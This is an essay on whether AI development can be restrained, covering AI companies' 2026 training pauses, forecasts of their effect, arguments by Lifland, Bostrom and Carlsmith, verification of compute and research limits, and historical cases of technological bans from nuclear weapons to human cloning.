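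Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera, but he cannot compel any state to join one. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, then proposed an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. But Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law, so the law may stall if those talks do. None of the three initiatives yet requires any company to train models more slowly.

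### Too little, too much, or too lonely

The companies arguably showed real restraint. The employees' statement described pressure not to slow down alone, yet two leading companies then slowed down without a law or a treaty. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, neither would have had a reason to. Anthropic also moved people and computing power away from work that would have brought in money sooner. But the delays were short compared with the companies' leads, and OpenAI's troubles in the autumn may have meant that Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies will accept delays of weeks than that they would let a competitor overtake them.

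Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks weeks are far too little. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has built a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. The group used the model to estimate how long each measure would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
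|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it suspects that its model slightly understates the effect. These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they rest on assumptions that nobody can yet check about how much AI contributes to research. Still, the reason for the small figure is plausible. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods while they wait, so they may start in January with a better plan than they had in November.

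If Lifland is right, Anthropic also gave up less by delaying than Amodei suggests. A delay that slows dangerous capabilities by three days can hardly shorten a lead in those capabilities by six weeks. The delay could still cost Anthropic revenue, because customers would get its next large model later.

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals for legislation but disagrees about what they could achieve. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that to take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade Chinese leaders that the United States was serious about a joint slowdown, and then try to negotiate one. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as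 slowly as it could without losing. He also prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research to a rule that lets companies go ahead once their safeguards are good enough, because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to avoid contested judgements about safeguards.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions Amodei's "race to the top". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to speed up, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate" for what it is trying to build.

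Others worry that a delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops this argument by comparing building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. In a simplified calculation where superintelligence could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would on balance benefit people now alive only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

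That condition is easy to meet if Amodei is right that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger, but hard to meet if researchers would learn almost nothing. Bostrom concludes that on many assumptions it is best to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. A waiting period between training a model and using it is closer to that advice than a general halt.

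Some critics fear that a pause would never end, pointing to bans on human cloning and embryo editing that have no agreed date or test for lifting them. The companies' own pauses suggest that a pause could instead end too soon, since OpenAI resumed within two weeks. An official limit could last longer, because an agency that lengthens a waiting period will be blamed if it shortens the period again and something goes wrong, but will get little blame for cures that arrive late. A law could reduce the risk of a restriction lasting too long by stating in advance what evidence would end it, or by expiring unless Congress renews it.

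The remaining objection is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to a careless one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, though it could still be worthwhile if it persuaded others to stop. If a joint slowdown raised that chance to 95%, Anthropic would need more than a 57% chance of bringing one about for stopping to be the better bet. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can apply it to itself, so companies that each believe they are the safest builder will all conclude that they have a duty to keep going.

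### What each view predicts for 2027

If the restraint is as serious as Anthropic claims, the company should be willing to postpone training again in January should its safeguards fall short, and to lengthen the 14-day wait as AI takes over more of its research. Starting in January would not show bad faith if evaluators could confirm that security and alignment had improved. Other companies should also adopt waiting periods. Pauses that happened only after embarrassing incidents and ended as soon as press coverage declined would suggest that the restraint is less serious than Anthropic claims.

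Lifland's estimates imply that present measures will hardly slow AI progress, so METR or similar groups should find that AI research is still accelerating. Amodei feared a botnet in 6 to 12 months, or between about March and September 2027. An attack on the scale he feared would strengthen the case for a much longer pause. The absence of an attack would be harder to interpret, because better security might have prevented one.

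People who fear a permanent pause would expect new laws to have no end dates and agencies to lengthen waiting periods but never shorten them. One year is too short to test that fear, but the wording of any bill would provide some evidence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

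If a developer that slows down alone loses its lead, Anthropic should lose customers to rivals that did not wait, and Chinese models should close the remaining gap. American chip controls could hide the second effect by also slowing Chinese developers. The clearest evidence would be a company's decision to shorten its waiting period because a competitor had none.

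## What the cases share, and how AI compares

AI companies' pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, while states have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century.

| Case | Danger understood beforehand? | Who could proceed | What they gave up | Substitutes | Could others see cheating? | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, first builders | Mostly | A few states | A decisive weapon | None | Tests yes, research no | No |
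| Nuclear weapons, later states | Yes | Dozens of states | A deterrent | An ally's protection | Often | Mostly |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Many states | A weapon of doubtful use | Nuclear weapons, for some | Hardly | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA | No, only suspected | Few laboratories at first | Months of research | Weakened bacteria | Partly | Yes, until rules replaced it |
| Edited embryos | Partly | Many laboratories and clinics | Uncertain profits | Embryo testing | Not reliably | One known breach |
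| Mirror life | In outline | Nobody yet | Little | Mirror molecules | Probably, while it stays expensive | So far |
| CFCs | Not before 1974 | Few large producers | A cheap, useful product | Yes | Yes, in the air | Yes, after a delay |
| Solar geoengineering | Partly | A few large states | Little so far | Emission cuts, sea walls | Probably, at full scale | So far, but weakening |
| AI training in 2026 | Partly | A handful of companies | Weeks of progress | Existing models | Only from inside | For weeks |

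Across these cases, restraint was more closely related to how much people had to give up than to how well they understood the danger. People often went ahead despite knowing the danger, as the first nuclear states did when they built atomic bombs knowing what one would do to a city. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research, by contrast, held back over a danger that turned out to be small. Restraint failed completely when states expected to gain a decisive weapon and had nothing to use instead. It came most easily when people gave up little, as with mirror life, or could buy a substitute, as with CFCs.

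Nine cases are too few to show which factor matters most. The table lists five factors that could explain each outcome. If each factor were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Studies of other technologies can fill some of the gaps.

### What makes restraint easier

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the American security think tank CNAS, draws on two scholars who studied why some limits on weapons last. Sean Watts lists six properties of a weapon: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies already use it, whether their doctors can treat the wounds, how much it upsets the social or military order, and how notorious it is. Rebecca Crootof lists eight factors that affect a ban. Four concern the weapon: whether it causes needless suffering, strikes indiscriminately, is useful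 in war, and does something no other weapon can. The other four are how clear the ban is, whether it builds on an earlier treaty, what the public thinks, and how many countries join and which ones.

Watts and Crootof agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor in whether states give it up, but states have sometimes given up useful weapons. Poison gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes them slower and less accurate, yet most states have stopped using it. CNAS found that an agreement's legal status made little difference, and that armies held back mainly because they feared the enemy would respond in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it.

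For an AI company, the equivalent of military effectiveness is mostly profit. AI Impacts studied three valuable technologies that people held back from: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. AI companies can expect to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could. Technology companies have committed trillions of dollars to future spending, so the prospect of profit now weighs heavily against restraint.

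In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas names three features that have helped a state or company hold back on its own: a long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Maas thought AI lacked these features or had them only weakly. AI now lacks the first, because companies sell each generation of models while they develop the next.

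The number of developers is more encouraging. CNAS found that arms control works better when fewer countries have to agree, and a handful of companies in the United States and China train the strongest models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier. But the best downloadable models are only months behind the best commercial ones, so many more organisations can run and modify a strong model than can train one.

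Norms are also weaker in AI than in some of the other fields. AI Impacts found that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young, as when climate scientists avoided writing about geoengineering. AI already has a huge research literature, and many people have built careers in the field. The employees' statement of July 2026 shows that some of these people want a slowdown, but it did not make training stronger models disreputable.

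A limit also needs a clear line. "No gas" is simple, but according to CNAS, a ban on military AI would resemble a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". States did ban particular products of the industrial age, such as exploding bullets. A cap on the computing power used in training would likewise set a fairly clear line. Amodei's proposed waiting period is less clear, because it depends on what counts as a significant improvement.

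### Chips are easier to control than software

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Its main lesson is that governments control physical things much better than knowledge. Leaked nuclear secrets could not be taken back, so governments concentrated on uranium, plutonium, weapons tests and missiles. Encryption required no scarce material that governments could control in the same way. The US government tried to restrict the export of encryption software, but the code spread anyway, and American free-speech law made it doubtful that the controls were legal.

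The internet grew under open, shared standards, which suited it because its early developers saw no obvious threat to human safety. Genetic engineering fell in between, because the work was accessible but possibly dangerous, and researchers agreed that the risk was real. Vermeer concludes that AI could come under something like nuclear governance if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. Dangerous AI that many people could build would fit the genetic engineering model better. Vermeer classes genetic engineering as having no military use, at least in the policies of the Asilomar period, but the Soviet Union was already planning weapons based on it, which makes that model less reassuring than it looks.

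AI resembles nuclear weapons while a model is being trained, and encryption once the model is finished. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), but a small cluster can run the finished model. A few factories make virtually all the best chips, and new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature. The weights of the largest downloadable models, however, take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a government promised to delete a dangerous model, its rivals could not be sure that it had destroyed every copy. Preventing a training run is therefore much easier than containing the finished model.

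Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also asks which losses of control governments could reverse. Governments could reduce AI companies' political influence or change their minds about accepting inspectors, but recovering smuggled chips would be difficult. It would be almost impossible to make the world forget a better training method or to recall a dangerous model after its release. Governments had decades to strengthen the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, but with AI, a few years of delay could make some limits unenforceable.

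Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if all it can do is substantially help build a harmful successor. By that broad definition, companies may already have built a dangerous model, since AI does a growing share of their research. Limits on training might then need to be combined with limits on running models, which are harder to enforce because they would have to cover much smaller groups of chips.

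### How long a limit on chips would last

Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months. Suppose the leading developer stops and a secret project with a tenth of its computing power continues. The project could match the leader once the requirement falls tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would take about four and a half years.

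Some estimates are much higher, and Barnett gives a range from 3 to 60 times a year. At 3 times, the secret project would catch up about as quickly as in Carlsmith's example. At 60 times, it would catch up in seven months with a tenth of the computing power, or in just over a year with a hundredth. With a range this wide, nobody can say whether a cap on training would last one year or several.

These calculations assume that research continues at its present speed, but a ban should slow it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed tenfold as a result, the secret project with a tenth of the computing power would need about 22 years. But AI systems that do research could make up for missing scientists, and a country's own law would not deter its government if that government were running the secret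 project.

### Checking that research has stopped

A lasting limit would therefore have to cover research as well as chips. Scher, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 28 possible ways for countries that distrust each other to check compliance. Eight are meant to detect secret projects, twelve to monitor organisations known to have the relevant skills, five to check how owners use registered chips, and three to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

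Several of the methods are ready now. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers, use their intelligence agencies, and require several employees of each company to sign statements that no banned work is under way. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes could also look for banned research, much as American nuclear inspectors have worked full-time at power plants since 1978. AI tools could review a company's code and report only violations, which would protect its other secrets, but inspectors would need to know that nobody had tricked the tools.

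Early experiments are much harder to find. According to research Scher cites, developers worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers also need to test them at full scale, which takes far more computing power. Inspectors could therefore check the training runs in registered data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might still invent a new method, but it could not exploit that method in the world's largest data centres.

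Secret data centres are the most difficult problem, and they become more dangerous as AI takes over research. At present, a government hiding a project must recruit rare experts, and others may notice when they disappear from public work. If AI can do their work, the government needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. On the other hand, monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists.

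Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be. That uncertainty carries some weight because the institute drafted the treaty that verification would support and has an interest in finding it workable. The methods available now resemble those that failed to reveal the full Soviet biological weapons programme until scientists defected. They might catch a company more easily than a determined state. Scher acknowledges that they could also help a government spy on its critics or suppress legitimate research.

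### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joseph Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, supports restraint despite these difficulties. Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, so people will eventually lose control of AI if each generation arrives before they can make it safe. AI systems may do most of the research, but they will need time too. A developer acting alone could make time by using its lead to work on safety or by dropping out of the race. The first option works only while the lead lasts, and the second leaves the other developers as dangerous as before. Carlsmith is most hopeful about national laws, which could hold every company in a country to the same standard, and much less hopeful about agreements between rival states.

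Carlsmith also disputes the common assumption that two countries racing to build superintelligence must be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. To see the incentives, suppose that a future your country leads is worth 1 to you, one your rival leads is worth 0.5, a shared future is worth 0.75 and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. Your expected results are:

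| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each side does best to wait if its rival waits, and to rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If both sides see the situation this way, they mainly need to convince each other that they will wait. A side that assumes its rival is bound to rush can therefore cause the race.

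The result depends on how much each side fears the other's victory. If a future led by your rival were worth nothing to you and a shared future were worth 0.5, waiting together would give you 0.45, but rushing alone would give you 0.50. You would then rush whether or not your rival did, and the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith also accepts that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever its rival does.

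Like Bostrom, Carlsmith weighs the benefits of delaying AI against the deaths that would occur in the meantime, but he also counts future generations. For them, the main downside of waiting is the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. A delay is then worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this is quite easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The case for delay would weaken if other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, grew in the meantime.

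Carlsmith's largest worry about restraint in practice is that it could concentrate power. Aviation regulators can approve aircraft without building them, but rival states have no comparable neutral regulator. Countries might merge their AI projects, or one country might use military supremacy to impose limits on the rest. Restraint could also let authoritarian states catch up with democratic ones. A long halt might let unused chips and methods accumulate, leading to a burst of rapid progress when it ended.

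Approving the next model would also be difficult, because inspectors would need to see how a developer had made its model safe, which might mean seeing its most valuable secrets. If some inspectors came from a rival country, the developer would expect those secrets to leak, perhaps into a project the agreement was meant to prevent. A complete ban avoids this problem, but it gives people no agreed way to resume development once they have learned enough.

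Carlsmith concludes that governments and companies should try hard to gain the ability to slow AI down, and that even a few years' delay could help greatly. He thinks a large coalition could probably enforce limits on computing power for that long, but that progress in methods might defeat a pause lasting decades. He therefore opposes giving up alignment research to campaign for a ban. He disagrees with people such as Lifland, who expects that making AI safe will take many years. If Lifland is right, the pause Carlsmith thinks is achievable would be too short.

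### The case that bans only postpone

Many people doubt that restraint can last. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. For example, Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with a rotating screw, and helicopters arrived a few centuries later. As knowledge spreads, most things also become cheaper to do, so more people are able to break a ban, and among enough people somebody will want to.

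Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce. No ban Sandberg examined was completely effective. AI already has two of the features that Sandberg finds tend to make bans fail, strong incentives to develop it and many parties involved. It is also becoming easier to hide, which is the third, as better methods steadily reduce the equipment it needs. On this reasoning, present limits would delay dangerous AI until it became cheap enough for a small group to build in secret.

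The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion from history. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, he describes looking for every case in the past 1,000 years in which a nation, culture or religious group officially banned a technology. He found only about 40. Few of the bans lasted long, and the more recent ones were shorter. A technology banned in one place flourished in another and later returned. "Prohibitions are in effect postponements," he writes, though he grants that a delay can be useful, such as when a better technology replaces the unwanted one in the meantime.

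Resistance to profitable machines has an especially poor record. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes the monk Filippo de Strata, who campaigned against printing in Venice in the 1470s, partly because his monastery sold handwritten books. The city's ruler ignored him. In the 1810s, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their trades. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Britain had as many as a million textile workers, but only a few thousand were active Luddites. Most people gained from cheaper cloth and had little reason to help the Luddites.

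The same could happen with AI, since cheaper legal advice helps far more people than it harms. But AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors and writers, who have much more political influence than nineteenth-century weavers had. The Luddites are also an imperfect guide to catastrophic risk, because they wanted to protect their livelihoods from machines that made most other people richer. A catastrophe would harm the buyers, investors and builders too, so they have more reason to support limits if they believe in the danger.

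AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that ordinary institutions have held some technologies back for about 50 years. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply about 56% of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, because safety rules made new plants too expensive. Research also slowed elsewhere, because expertise is concentrated in a few places and does not simply move abroad. This happened without the world police state that some critics think a long halt to AI would require. But a reactor is far easier to find than a small experiment on a few chips, and Carlsmith fears that closely policing AI research would require frightening surveillance.

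Confident predictions that a technology was inevitable have also been wrong. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls Richard Seed, a physicist who announced that he would clone a human being and wrote, "If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001 a magazine predicted on its cover that somebody would do it within 12 months. Most countries banned human cloning instead. Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* describes the same "someone else will" reasoning in AI laboratories. However, AI is in much greater demand than cloning was, and Sandberg thinks the cloning bans succeeded simply because hardly anyone wanted a clone.

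The completion conjecture is hard to test because it sets no date. If nobody has built something after 50 years, a believer can still say that somebody will. Even if the conjecture is true, a ban that only postponed superintelligence could be worthwhile if people used the time to make it safe, because Sandberg thinks the order in which technologies arrive can greatly change how dangerous they are.

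### Why both records mislead

Kelly's finding that modern bans are shorter depends partly on which bans he counted. His chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that had ended. Suppose that in every century half of all bans last 5 years and half last 100. All the bans that began 300 years ago have ended, and they lasted about 52 years on average. Of the bans that began 10 years ago, only the 5-year ones have ended, so the average is 5. The chart would show bans getting much shorter even though their actual lengths hadn't changed. Faster technological change may have shortened bans, but the chart can't establish that.

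His older cases are uncertain too. Kelly writes that Japan outlawed guns for a century, while Maas says the ban lasted 250 years. Sandberg warns that China's bans on sea trade changed repeatedly in purpose and severity, so how long they lasted and what they achieved are debatable.

The evidence for restraint has a different bias. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers find cases by brainstorming, reading and asking other people for examples of technologies that somebody resisted. This is a good way to learn how restraint can work, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because the search starts with apparent successes.

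Other cases of restraint may be missing because nobody remembers them. Maas points out that histories give much more attention to the weapons armies built than to those they rejected. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, or of the "death dust" radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Historians who do remember such a project may wrongly assume that it could never have worked. But some projects really were useless or too expensive, so dropping them took no restraint.

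These errors can be large. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous technologies, people built 60, dropped 30 for lack of interest, and dropped 10 because of the danger. A historian who remembers every technology that was built but only a tenth of those dropped will count 4 abandoned out of 64, or 6%. A historian who finds all 40 dropped technologies and assumes each was dropped because of the danger will report 40%. The true figure is 14%, because people wanted 70 of the technologies and gave up 10 of those because of the danger.

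A list made before anyone knows the outcome avoids most of this bias. McNamara's list of likely nuclear states is one example, and half the countries on it never built the bomb. Maas reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This is probably the best evidence that governments can turn down a powerful technology. But it covers only one technology, which needs scarce material and earns no profit, and several of the states that went without it relied on an ally's nuclear weapons.

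In a review of 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz reports critics' objections that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The most important difference may be how much failure people could survive. AI Impacts notes that the danger from most technologies grows with the amount in use, so two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. Limits on nuclear weapons count as a partial success even though nine states have the weapons. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, limits on AI that worked only as well as the nuclear ones would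 fail.
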